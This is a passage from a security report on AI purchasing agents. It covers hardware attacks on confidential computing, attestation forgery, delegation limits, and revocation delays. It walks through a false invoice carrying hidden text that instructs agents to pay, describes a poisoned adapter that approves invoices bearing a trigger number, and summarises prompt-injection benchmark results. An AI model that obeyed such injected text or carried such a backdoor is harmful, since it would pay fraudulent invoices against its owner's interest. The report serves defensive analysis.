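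The operator has to install the fix, so the company's verifier has to enforce it by refusing any firmware version lower than the one AMD publishes for repaired chips.

The company also has to know that the flaw exists. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD in August 2025, and AMD published its notice in April 2026. The researchers point out that cloud providers have to hear about such a flaw before their customers do, so that the providers can repair it, even though a provider may be the attacker.

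#### The next flaw in the same place

In November 2026 an ETH Zurich team that included some of the same researchers disclosed another attack on the same start-up step. According to *Mior* (2026), the attack sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The team believes the security processor reads its entries back to check them, so they used a graphics card, which could return the expected values.

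The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also faked attestation reports by copying a measurement. Mior needs control of the hypervisor, the BIOS and a plug-in device, such as the graphics card that a server running AI models usually already has. The flaw is separate from the one behind Fabricked, and the fix for Fabricked does not address it.

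Other attacks have exploited the same security processor. *RMPocalypse*, from October 2025, showed that overwriting 8 bytes of the ownership table during start-up compromised the whole table. *BreakFAST* redirected the security processor's memory accesses to other components on the chip, and succeeded every time at forging attestation and enabling debugging on both Zen 4 and Zen 5. In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the security processor lose track of recent changes that were still in the main processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. This let them read and write memory inside a virtual machine that had passed attestation. AMD evidently describes the same flaw in *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, but rates it only 4.0 and says that an attack depends on precise timing.

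In most of these cases, the security processor relied on a setting the operator could change. AMD has fixed the flaws one at a time, and researchers will probably find more.

These AMD flaws do not show that Intel's chips are safer. Researchers can find them partly because AMD publishes much of the relevant source code. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's equivalent checks but gave up because Intel does not document them. In November 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported more than 200 newly disclosed vulnerabilities from the two companies, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software.

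### Can a key leak while the memory stays closed?

An operator can sometimes attack a protected program without opening its memory. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues interfered with how AMD processors track a program's stack, the working memory that holds the program's place and current values. The host can shift the program's position in the stack, so the program continues with the wrong data. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attacker can use this to recover a full-length RSA private key from one faulty signature.

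One bad signature is enough because of how RSA software usually works. To save time, it computes a signature in two halves, one for each of the two secret prime numbers that multiply to give n. In the toy RSA key used earlier, n = 33, which is 3 × 11, and the correct signature on 5 is 14. An error in only the half for 3 could produce 25 instead. Anyone can then check the signature with the public exponent:

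25³ = 16, with remainders after division by 33.

The answer should have been 5. The difference, 16 − 5 = 11, is one of the secret primes, and anyone who has the primes can compute the private key. With full-size numbers, the difference is a multiple of one prime, which reveals that prime just as easily. AMD released updates for StackWarp in July and October 2025.

Skyfall, which a team at ETH Zurich and Google made public in the same week as Mior, reads data without changing it. The hypervisor deliberately makes a protected machine fail to start. By the time the start fails, the processor has already loaded part of the machine's saved state into its cache. The data stays there, and the hypervisor can recover some of it through a known timing leak. *SKYFALL* (2027), which is due to appear at a conference next year, traces the leak to a shortcut in the cache, where the processor predicts the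 location of data from a short hash of its address. Two unrelated addresses can have the same hash.

The team recovered a disk-encryption key this way, but only after changing the test machine's operating system to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on. An operator who changed the purchasing agent's operating system like this would also change the agent's measurement. The team says a real attacker could instead use an existing tool to advance the machine one step at a time until the key appeared.

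#### Reading the prompt from its footprints

For an agent, the most revealing of these leaks may be on Intel hardware. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) worked out what a protected machine was reading by watching which parts of memory it used, without decrypting anything.

Before a language model can process text, a program called a tokeniser converts each word or part of a word into a number by looking it up in a table. If "budget" is in slot 45 and "toner" is in slot 812, someone running the host who sees accesses to those slots in that order learns that the text contains "budget toner". The table's layout is public, so they can do this for the whole prompt. Confidential mode on the graphics processor doesn't help, because the tokeniser runs on the main processor before the model starts.

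The attack runs entirely in the host's software and worked on all three generations of Intel server processors that the researchers tried. Intel's threat model, its statement of which attacks the technology should resist, excludes such side channels, which leaves the fix to whoever writes the agent's software. Hornetz and colleagues built a lookup table whose pattern of accesses does not depend on the text, and found the slowdown acceptable for a tokeniser with 128,000 entries. They also suggest that the protected machine could watch for unusual activity that would reveal an attack.

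The purchasing agent's budgets and supplier emails are probably more exposed to this attack than its signing key, because well-written signing code avoids memory accesses that depend on the key. The researchers did recover a key, but from an old style of encryption code that looks up values in tables.

| Attack | What the operator must control | What the operator gains | Chips | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
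| Fabricked | hypervisor and BIOS | reading and changing memory, false attestation | shown on Zen 5; AMD also lists fixes for older generations | firmware, late 2025 |
| Mior | hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device | the same | shown on Zen 5; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | security firmware dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for December |
| Staleus | hypervisor | reading and changing memory | fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC | firmware, late 2025 |
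| StackWarp | host software | control over a program's execution, and so its keys | AMD Zen | updates in July and October 2025 |
| Skyfall | hypervisor | some reading | AMD EPYC | processor update dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for November |
| TDXRay | hypervisor | inferring what the machine reads | three generations of Intel Xeon | changes to the protected software |

### What changes when someone can touch the memory?

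An *interposer* is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, where it can observe or disturb the traffic to the processor. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used one in *TEE.fail*, an attack on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory. Their equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The interposer in TEE.fail only reads memory traffic, all of which is encrypted. But Intel and AMD use a form of encryption in which the same value, written to the same address, always produces the same encrypted data. Someone watching the wires can therefore tell when a value repeats. If a signing program writes one value whenever a secret bit is 0 and another whenever it is 1, the pattern of repeats reveals the bits. The one-time number k in the toy signature is such a secret, and knowing k was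 enough to calculate d.

AMD has an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted data, but it doesn't stop an interposer, which takes the data from the wires. The researchers extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems, including, in some cases, the attestation keys of fully updated machines. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) says the attack takes three minutes. He notes that the attacker must also have compromised the operating system's kernel, but a hostile operator already controls it.

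#### Memory that is out of date

An attacker can do more by changing memory than by only reading it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer that discards chosen writes to memory. Its parts cost $159, excluding labour and design. The processor doesn't detect the missing writes and later reads the old data as if it were current.

This works because the encryption does not guarantee *freshness*. The processor can decrypt what it reads, but it cannot check whether this is the latest version. The designs leave out this guarantee so that they can protect the large memory of a cloud server. An interposer can, in effect, roll back one location in memory while the rest of the machine keeps running.

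On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues dropped the writes with which Intel's trusted firmware clears a new address table, a list of the physical memory that a virtual machine may use. The table kept entries that the researchers had prepared, and their own virtual machine could then reach any address in the server. This step worked every time. They used it in two ways:

- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debugging mode and copied its memory. Each try had a 50% chance of success, as with Fabricked. Afterwards they restored the original settings, which left the victim running with no sign of the attack.
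- They replaced the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled, and Intel's firmware then produced a valid report describing a trusted one.

TDX has an optional stronger mode that checks memory integrity cryptographically, which prevents the attack on the victim's debugging switch but not the forged measurement. DDRop also interferes with protected machines on AMD SEV-SNP. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack of its kind on DDR5. Earlier interposers that altered memory worked only with the older DDR4. DDRop runs at full speed, while earlier interposers for DDR5 had to slow the machine down, which made them easier to notice.

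#### Is a physical attack a fair test?

The manufacturers say that physical attacks are outside their threat model. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to release mitigations for TEE.fail. However, AMD released fixes for a different attack that needs physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), as an extra precaution while maintaining that the attack was out of scope.

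De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can reach the servers. They list three ways an attacker could get brief physical access to the hardware: a technician or contractor could already have access to the racks, somebody could tamper with a memory module during delivery, or the authorities could compel the provider to open the server. The attacker needs this access only once, because the attack then runs in software.

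The manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for a product, since protecting memory against them reduces speed or capacity. But it makes the usual promise much narrower. DDRop and TEE.fail change little if the purchasing agent's company wants protection from a remote intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, because the intruder would need an accomplice in the building. The exclusion matters more if the company wants protection from the cloud provider itself, which can always carry out a physical attack.

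### Why is a stolen attestation key worse than a stolen agent key?

A thief who steals the purchasing agent's private key can impersonate only that agent, but one who steals a processor's attestation key can forge evidence of protected environments that do not exist.

Suppose the company's verifier accepts any genuine processor of the right type, and the thief has extracted a from a second-hand server.

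1. The thief picks the private key 6 and computes the public key Q′ = (16, 13).
2. The verifier sends a nonce, n.
3. On an ordinary laptop, the thief writes the report R = (m, v, H(Q′, n)), using the purchasing agent's approved measurement for m and an up-to-date firmware version for v.
4. The thief signs R with a and sends it with the server's real certificates.

The verifier finds a valid signature, an approved measurement, current firmware, and the right key and nonce. If the company keeps the card processor's API key with a key broker, the broker encrypts it to Q′ and sends it to the thief. The thief has never had access to the agent's host, and no protected environment was involved.

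By changing m, the thief can also pose as the payroll agent, or as another company's agent if that company's verifier also accepts the processor. Rejecting Q′ doesn't help for long, because the thief can quickly make a new key pair. Verifiers have to reject the attestation key itself, which they can't do until somebody discovers that it leaked. The same was true of the Microsoft signing key that Storm-0558 used, but a thief can look for an attestation key in any suitable server they can buy.

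To forge a measurement with Fabricked, Mior or DDRop, the attacker has to control the server that produces each false report, whereas an extracted key can be used from anywhere.

TEE.fail also used extracted keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential mode, so that AI workloads could run unprotected while appearing protected. A purchasing agent that checked the attestation of a language model server running this way would send its budgets and contracts to a machine whose operator could read them.

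### When the report is genuine but the machine is the wrong one

An attacker may be able to get around attestation without forging anything. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, so that a client can check the software at the other end before sending a secret. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues formally analysed the protocol, checking a mathematical model of it for ways to break its guarantees. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports their finding that an attacker can divert a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised one without the client's knowledge.

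This happens because a report identifies a machine's software but not its location or owner. Suppose the company's key broker opens a connection to the purchasing agent on a rented server in Frankfurt, and an attacker on the network redirects it to a server in a garage. That server has a genuine Intel processor and runs an exact copy of the agent's software, so its report is authentic and its measurement is on the approved list. The broker therefore releases the API key. The software would keep the key secret, but the attacker has fitted the server with an interposer that exposes it.

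In a relay attack, the client verifies one machine but encrypts its data to another. The natural defence is to tie the report to the connection, as the hash of Q did in the earlier attestation steps. Sardar and colleagues tested seven ways to do this, and none prevented relay attacks. A hash of Q fails if the private key for Q has leaked, because the attacker can then complete the connection from another machine while the genuine one supplies the report.

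SC Media reports that the affected systems include Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. One entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity. The IETF's SEAT working group is using formal verification as it writes a standard for attested connections. Other responses have followed, including TL-SLatch in September 2026.

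Binding the attestation report more securely to the connection cannot solve the whole problem. In the garage example, the report and the connection belong to the same machine, so the broker is talking to the machine it checked. But the broker also needs evidence that this machine is the server the company rented. An ordinary TLS certificate for the server's name provides some evidence, as long as the attacker cannot obtain one, so a client should check the name as well as the attestation.

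### Can somebody vouch for the machine?

This evidence is stronger when it identifies the hardware. An organisation can sign a statement that a particular processor belongs to a machine it manages, and the verifier can require that statement along with the attestation report. Intel's ownership endorsements and a design called TEE Anchor aim to prove who manages a machine.

Such a proof adds about 5 milliseconds, which the purchasing agent's owner would not notice beside the seconds that attestation can take.

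In return, the verifier can reject the server in the garage, because it is not on any list. It can also reject the thief with the laptop if the attestation key came from a second-hand server. The thief would need the key of a processor that the chosen provider manages. Getting it would require access to hardware inside one of the provider's guarded data centres, which is much harder than buying a used server.

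But an ownership proof depends on the provider that signs it, which has to keep its list of machines accurate, remove those it sells, and protect its signing key. Its own technicians can still fit an interposer to a listed machine, and a court can still order it to let somebody else do so. The company again relies on some of the people Bursell wanted to shut out, though only on those who guard the building and the list.

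How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. With patched protected hardware on a known provider's premises, an administrator who wants the purchasing agent's key needs an unpublished flaw or a visit to the rack with a purpose-built circuit board. Few people would go to that trouble for an agent that buys toner. The key to an agent that can move millions of dollars would be worth far more than the $159 of parts, and an attacker could also use an extracted attestation key against every other agent whose verifier accepts that machine.

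## Which limits on an agent's authority still hold after its key or machine is lost?

A company can limit what its purchasing agent's key can do, which makes the key less useful to a thief. The limit still holds after the host is compromised only if a party outside the host enforces it.

| Limit | Who enforces it | Does it hold against a hostile operator? |
|---|---|---|
| "Never spend over €500" in the prompt | the language model | no |
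| A check in the agent's code or in a tool server on the host | the host | no |
| A policy inside a trusted execution environment | the processor | only while the hardware's protection holds |
| A spending cap on the card | the bank | yes |
| Permission to read one folder | the file store | yes |
| Approval on the finance director's phone | the phone, and a card processor that refuses payments without the approval | yes |

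Rules inside the agent help against honest mistakes, but they can fail even when no one has taken over the machine. Ganesan describes coding agents with internal safeguards that the contents of a code repository could switch off.

An outside limit can also fail if the agent's credentials are enough to change it. If the agent's login gives access to the card's settings, the operator can raise the cap before spending, much as Resolv's attackers edited the policy that protected its signing key. Whoever enforces the limit must also keep any running total, because the operator can roll back one stored on the host.

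### Tokens that expire sooner and permit less

A short token life still limits an agent's authority after its key or machine is lost, because the card processor checks the expiry time against its own clock. The operator cannot extend a token by changing the host's clock. The OpenID Foundation group recommends that each token work for only one tool and one operation, and that the agent be unable to renew it without a new policy check. The Confidential Computing Consortium recommends identities that last only while a program runs, from seconds to minutes. But an operator who still controls the agent can keep requesting new tokens, and those requests will usually pass the policy check.

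Delegation puts credentials on more machines. If the purchasing agent asks a helper agent on another machine to order toner, the helper needs only a small part of the purchasing agent's authority. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. The holder adds conditions, called *caveats*, which later holders cannot remove.

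A macaroon relies on HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key. Nobody can compute the HMAC of a message without the key, and the result does not reveal the key.

1. The card processor picks a root key K, which it keeps secret. It gives the purchasing agent an identifier and s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).
2. The agent adds a caveat and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount ≤ €500").
3. It adds another and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "payee = Toner Ltd").
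4. It sends the helper the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁.

A toy version replaces HMAC with the remainder when (key + message)² is divided by 143. The key K is 52, the identifier is 9, and the two caveats are 31 and 20.

s₀ = (52 + 9)² = 3

s₁ = (3 + 31)² = 12

s₂ = (12 + 20)² = 23

When the helper orders toner, the card processor starts from K, repeats the three steps and gets 23. It then checks the payment against each caveat. If the helper had changed €500 to €5,000, for example turning 31 into 44, the processor would have got 49 instead of 23 and refused the payment. To remove the payee caveat, the helper would need s₁ = 12, but it has only 23. Anyone can work backwards from 23 by trying all the numbers below 143, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with real HMACs.

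This protects the company if it loses the helper's machine, but not if the purchasing agent's own host is compromised, because that host holds s₀, which works without either caveat. The company should therefore have the card processor, or a server of its own, add the most important caveats before the macaroon reaches the host.

A macaroon is still a bearer credential, so a thief can use a copy within its caveats. A *third-party caveat* makes this harder by requiring recent proof from another service, such as an approval service's agreement to the payment. Whoever adds the caveat picks a new key and includes two encrypted copies of it, one for the approval service and one for the card processor. If the approval service agrees, it uses that key to make a second macaroon, which can expire within seconds. An operator who has only the narrowed macaroon can't decrypt either copy, so they can't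 fake the approval.

Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires the secret key used to create it, and anyone with that key could create new macaroons. Madden (2024) shows how to add caveats, such as an earlier expiry, to OAuth tokens, but notes that macaroons have no formal standard. Other designs use signatures to narrow authority in the same way. In Ganesan's design, an agent that delegates a task signs a narrower mandate, which cannot add services or actions, extend the expiry or accept weaker key storage.

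### Mandates for payments

The best-developed mandates are for shopping. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can buy something while its owner is away.

1. The agent drafts two *open* mandates, one limiting what it may buy and the other what it may pay. Both contain the agent's public key.
2. A *trusted surface*, which is a screen run by ordinary code without a language model, shows them to the finance director for approval. The director's wallet or the agent's provider then signs them.
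3. The agent chooses some toner, and the supplier sends a signed checkout listing the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs two *closed* mandates for this purchase, tied to a hash of the checkout.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, compares the closed payment mandate with the open one before releasing them. The supplier does the same with the checkout mandates before completing the order.

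An open payment mandate can restrict the payees, the amount, the card and the payment date. A host that has the agent's key can sign closed mandates, but it can't loosen the open ones. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a verifier to reject any mandate containing a limit it doesn't recognise.

Limits on repeated use are weaker. An example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows up to $200 to one merchant and expires after an hour. Under AP2, the agent should not present another open mandate unless the last one was rejected, and should reduce its own mandate after a purchase. A hostile host can ignore both rules. If nobody else kept track, it could use the example mandate to order $200 worth of goods every 10 seconds, or $72,000 worth within the hour.

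The credential provider can prevent this by recording which mandates it has already accepted. AP2 also lets the owner set a total budget or a maximum number of payments, but both limits require someone to keep count. Farigate's *What your agent platform must present*, the documentation for a commercial AP2 verifier, states that the product records both limits but does not yet enforce them. An owner who sets a $1,000 budget in a mandate therefore needs to find out whether anyone is adding up the payments, and who.

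EMVCo, the technical body owned by six card networks including Visa and Mastercard, has identified the same problem and says that cumulative budgets and recurring purchases may need a shared record that several participants can consult. Its draft framework proposes "Intent Services" to hold that record. The draft came out on 1 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, and comments closed at the end of the month. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* notes that the draft places no new requirements on merchants yet. EMVCo may later work on standard ways to identify agents or to mark a payment as coming from one.

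AP2 is not finished either. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Google donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, and that Mastercard contributed a related design called Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is writing payment specifications from these contributions. In August, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described version 0.2.

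The card networks are also releasing their own products. Mastercard wants shopping agents to pay with tokenised cards, which replace the real card number with a substitute (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce*, 2026). In November Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026). The two networks are also working with Ant International, a payments company, to make their agent protocols compatible (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). For now, a company that wants a dependable limit on its purchasing agent should probably set an ordinary cap with its bank and treat the mandate as an extra check.

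### How quickly can the owner take authority back?

A thief can keep spending until somebody notices, the company revokes the credential, and the relying parties act on the revocation. How long the relying parties take depends on how each one learns of the revocation. Suppose the thief is making one $200 payment every 10 seconds and the company has just told its identity provider to stop issuing tokens to the agent.

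| How the card processor finds out | Longest delay | Further loss |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't, and the five-minute token expires | 5 minutes | $6,000 |
| It downloads a list of revoked tokens every minute | 1 minute | $1,200 |
| The identity provider sends it a signal, which takes 10 seconds | 10 seconds | $200 |
| It asks the identity provider about every payment | none | $0 |

Checking every payment with the identity provider is safest, but then the agent cannot buy anything when the provider is down. Services can avoid this dependence by notifying each other of security events, such as a revoked login. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which became a final specification in 2025, is a standard way to do this. Since a notification may get lost, tokens still need to expire quickly.

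In Ganesan's design, the authenticator also receives these signals and destroys the agent's keys when the identity provider revokes them. On a compromised host, the operator can block the signal or stop the authenticator. The operator cannot block the signal to the card processor, because it does not pass through the host.

When an agent that uses 30 services has its authority revoked, it keeps some of that authority until the slowest service applies the revocation. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a proposal from a banking standards body, claims that AP2 has a severe form of this problem because removing an agent from the approved list requires a manual update at every payment processor. BIAN is promoting a rival protocol, and its criticism may be out of date because its comparison uses mandate names that AP2 dropped in version 0.2.

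Revocation is also easier when the agent has an identity of its own. The OpenID Foundation group wants companies to be able to cut off one agent immediately without locking out its user or other agents. It warns that an agent may still have permissions, or tokens that let it request new ones, after it finishes its task. Nobody is likely to be watching such an agent, so a thief could use it for a long time.

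### The $72,000 theft with better limits

The stolen card token in the earlier example allowed a $200 payment every 10 seconds for an hour, or $72,000 in total. The company could shorten the token's life to five minutes, have the bank cap spending at $2,000 a day, or have the bank accept only a fixed list of payees. The table shows the largest possible loss under each limit, for a thief who copied one token and for a thief who can keep getting new ones. The first thief's payments do not run past midnight. The second thief starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and goes unnoticed for 60 hours.

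| Limits | One copied token | New tokens for 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token only | $72,000 | $4.32 million |
| Five-minute token | $6,000 | $4.32 million |
| $2,000 daily cap | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Fixed payees | $72,000, all to listed suppliers | $4.32 million, all to listed suppliers |
| All three | $2,000, all to listed suppliers | $8,000, all to listed suppliers |

When all three limits apply, the daily cap determines how much the thief can take. The thief reaches it after ten payments, so the token's life would reduce the loss only if it were under 100 seconds. Shortening it makes no difference if the thief can get new tokens.

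The thief could take $8,000 because the cap resets at midnight and the 60 hours from Friday evening span four calendar days. If the bank instead capped spending over any 24 hours, the thief could reach the cap three times and take $6,000. Either way, the real agent may be unable to buy anything until the cap resets.

The list of payees does not reduce the total the thief can spend, but it makes the theft much less profitable. Unless one of the suppliers is an accomplice, the thief can only order goods that the company might be able to return. The company should also prevent changes to the delivery address, or the thief could have $2,000 worth of toner sent elsewhere and sell it.

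### Why a read quota is weaker than a spending cap

Suppose the finance folder contains 2,000 one-megabyte documents. As in the earlier example, a thief can copy all of them before a five-minute token expires. If the file store limits the agent to reading 40 documents a day, the thief gets 40 on the first day and 160 over the same weekend. Copying the whole folder would take 50 days, which gives the company a reasonable chance of noticing.

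The quota limits how many documents the thief gets, but the thief can choose the 40 most sensitive ones, and nobody can undo their disclosure. The file store also has no equivalent of the payee list, because it cannot control where documents go once they reach the host.

Narrower permission helps more. If the agent can read only the 25 toner contracts, the thief can read those but not the payroll files or the other suppliers' prices, however long the theft lasts. However, the agent then can't compare toner spending with the rest of the budget, which may be part of its job.

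### What these limits cost

Requiring approval on the director's phone could stop almost any of the thief's payments, but the director has to answer every request. If the agent makes 20 purchases a day, one after another, and the director takes ten minutes to answer each request, the agent spends three hours and 20 minutes a day waiting. The OpenID Foundation group warns that an agent may perform hundreds or thousands of actions in a session, and that people who get so many requests approve them by reflex. It recommends that owners decide in advance which actions need approval, as in Ganesan's design, and have the authorisation system enforce those rules.

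The card processor has to check the day's total as well as each payment when deciding whether to require approval. If approval were required only for single payments over $200, the thief in the example would never trigger it, because every payment is exactly $200.

An attacker who controls the host may also try to deceive the person approving a purchase. In AP2, the agent writes the mandate that the director sees. In one published example, the purchase of a $150 rabbit, the wallet receives the text for the confirmation screen separately from the mandates to sign. Unless the wallet checks that the two match, the attacker can show the director one purchase and get a signature on another.

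AP2 also allows the trusted surface to be another part of the agent provider's application. If that part runs on the agent's host, the operator can change what it displays or approve the mandate without asking anyone. The trusted surface needs to be on a device that the operator does not control, such as the director's phone. Even then, the phone can show only the proposed purchase, and the operator can still use the host to give a false reason for it, such as that the office has run out of toner.

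Many owners will want to approve payments anyway. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

Tight mandates have a different drawback, which is that they restrict the agent's own decisions. If a mandate specifies the supplier, the product and the price, the agent has almost nothing left to decide, and a recurring order would work as well. A thief can use whatever authority the agent has but does not need that day. If the agent normally spends $600, a $2,000 cap leaves $1,400 for the thief. A $700 cap would leave only $100, but the agent could not replace a broken printer without asking.

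For a purchasing agent, a fixed list of payees is probably the least disruptive limit. A company rarely needs a new supplier within the hour, and the director can approve each new supplier once instead of approving every order.

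## What dangers remain when the host can neither read nor alter the agent?

Suppose the purchasing agent runs in a flawless trusted execution environment (TEE), nobody can tamper with the memory, and the verifier performs every check. The host's operator then cannot read the agent's private key or change its prompt. The agent can still do the wrong thing by itself, and the protection against the operator also prevents anyone else from inspecting the agent.

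### What a valid attestation report leaves open

An attestation report identifies the software that started in a TEE but doesn't show whether that software is any good. Forough and colleagues list several remaining dangers.

The agent may pursue a bad goal. If the company tells it to cut printing costs and it cancels the printers' maintenance contract, the TEE executes that decision like any other. Examining the measured model beforehand would probably not have revealed the problem. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, points out that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights.

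Someone may have poisoned the model before the company measured it. Suppose a contractor trains the adapter that adjusts the model to the company's purchasing rules, and teaches it to approve any invoice with a certain reference number. The security team's tests don't include that number, so the adapter passes and its hash goes on the approved list. From then on, attestation proves that the agent is running the approved adapter, but that adapter is poisoned. Forough and colleagues recommend reproducible builds and records of a model's training. However, repeating the training of a large model costs far more than rebuilding a program from its source.

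The agent's inputs may also be false. A supplier's agent can run in its own TEE and send a valid attestation report along with a price quote for toner that the supplier doesn't have.

Finally, the operator can still withhold or delay services the agent depends on. Forough and colleagues note that a cloud operator can refuse to run a confidential virtual machine, slow it down or delay the attestation service. The operator can also change what the agent buys by blocking connections selectively. Encryption hides the content of the agent's messages but usually not their destinations, so the operator can block every supplier except an accomplice. The agent may then buy from the only supplier it can reach.

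Restarting the agent can have a similar effect, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the agent contacts the accomplice first in one run in five. The operator can cut off the other runs and try again, and will need five starts on average. At 18 seconds per start, as in the Omega tests, that takes a minute and a half. The company could make both tricks easier to notice by recording every start outside the host and having the agent report unreachable suppliers.

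### A false invoice

An attacker who controls nothing on the host can still write something the agent will read. Suppose the finance director's mandate lets the agent pay up to €500 to any supplier that sends an invoice for printer supplies.

1. The attacker emails an invoice for €480 of toner that nobody ordered. It contains text addressed to AI agents, perhaps in white letters on a white background, claiming that the goods have arrived and that the agent must pay overdue invoices first.
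2. The agent opens the email inside the TEE and sends the text to its model with the rest of the task.
3. The model selects the "charge card" tool. The agent's program finds that the mandate covers the payment, and signs it.
4. The card processor checks the signature and the mandate, and pays.

Every check gives the correct answer, but the invoice is false and nothing in the system compares it with the facts. The signature is valid because the real agent made it, and the mandate covers €480 for toner. The measurement matches because nobody changed the software, so the configuration check that caught every altered agent in Nguyen and Husain's simulation would pass this one.

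Forough and colleagues explain that stronger authentication doesn't prevent prompt injection because the model's actions depend partly on the text it reads, and no formal marking reliably separates the director's instructions from a stranger's. They cite EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. A TEE would not have prevented this, because the assistant itself sent the data.

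Accounts departments have long guarded against false invoices by paying only when an invoice matches an order and a record of delivery. Ordinary code can apply the same rule to the agent's payments. The rule works only if the agent cannot create the order or the delivery record after reading the invoice. A fixed list of payees would also stop this attack, unless the attacker is on the list.

### How often do leading agents resist injection?

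Leading models resist most indirect prompt injection attempts, but how well they resist depends heavily on the attacker's skill and number of tries. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against agents built on 13 models from 2025. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer.

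Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually cannot do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Low rates add up over repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan test, in which a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts the rate was 33.6%, and with 100 it was 63%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 would be

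1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The measured rate is lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others and repetition helps little in the hard ones.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios using Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes.

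Protection against injection has not improved steadily. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking it. The researchers complain that Anthropic disclosed this quietly, under a reassuring headline.

A much harder test came from Google DeepMind in November 2026. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and building on each other's best attempts. The agents had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. Each attack aimed to trigger a tool call that was unrelated to the user's task and not necessarily harmful, such as recording a blood pressure reading when the task was to book a tutor, so a model couldn't pass just by recognising harm.

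| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted for 150 tries | Scenarios resisted for all tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacking agents in these tests used Gemini 4 Argon. When they used any of three weaker Gemini models instead, Gemini 4 Argon as the target resisted all 150 tries in every scenario. An agent that resists today's attackers may therefore fail against stronger ones next year, even if its own model stays the same.

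Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models. In a separate test with those defences on, their method succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 scenarios. But the attackers in that test used a weaker model, had 25 tries and faced different scenarios, so the defences may not account for the whole difference.

The false invoice resembles the goals in this experiment because paying for toner is part of the agent's job and looks harmless. The attacker can practise on the same model with a similar prompt. If the company publishes the agent's code so that outsiders can check its measurement, the attacker can practise on a close copy of the real agent.

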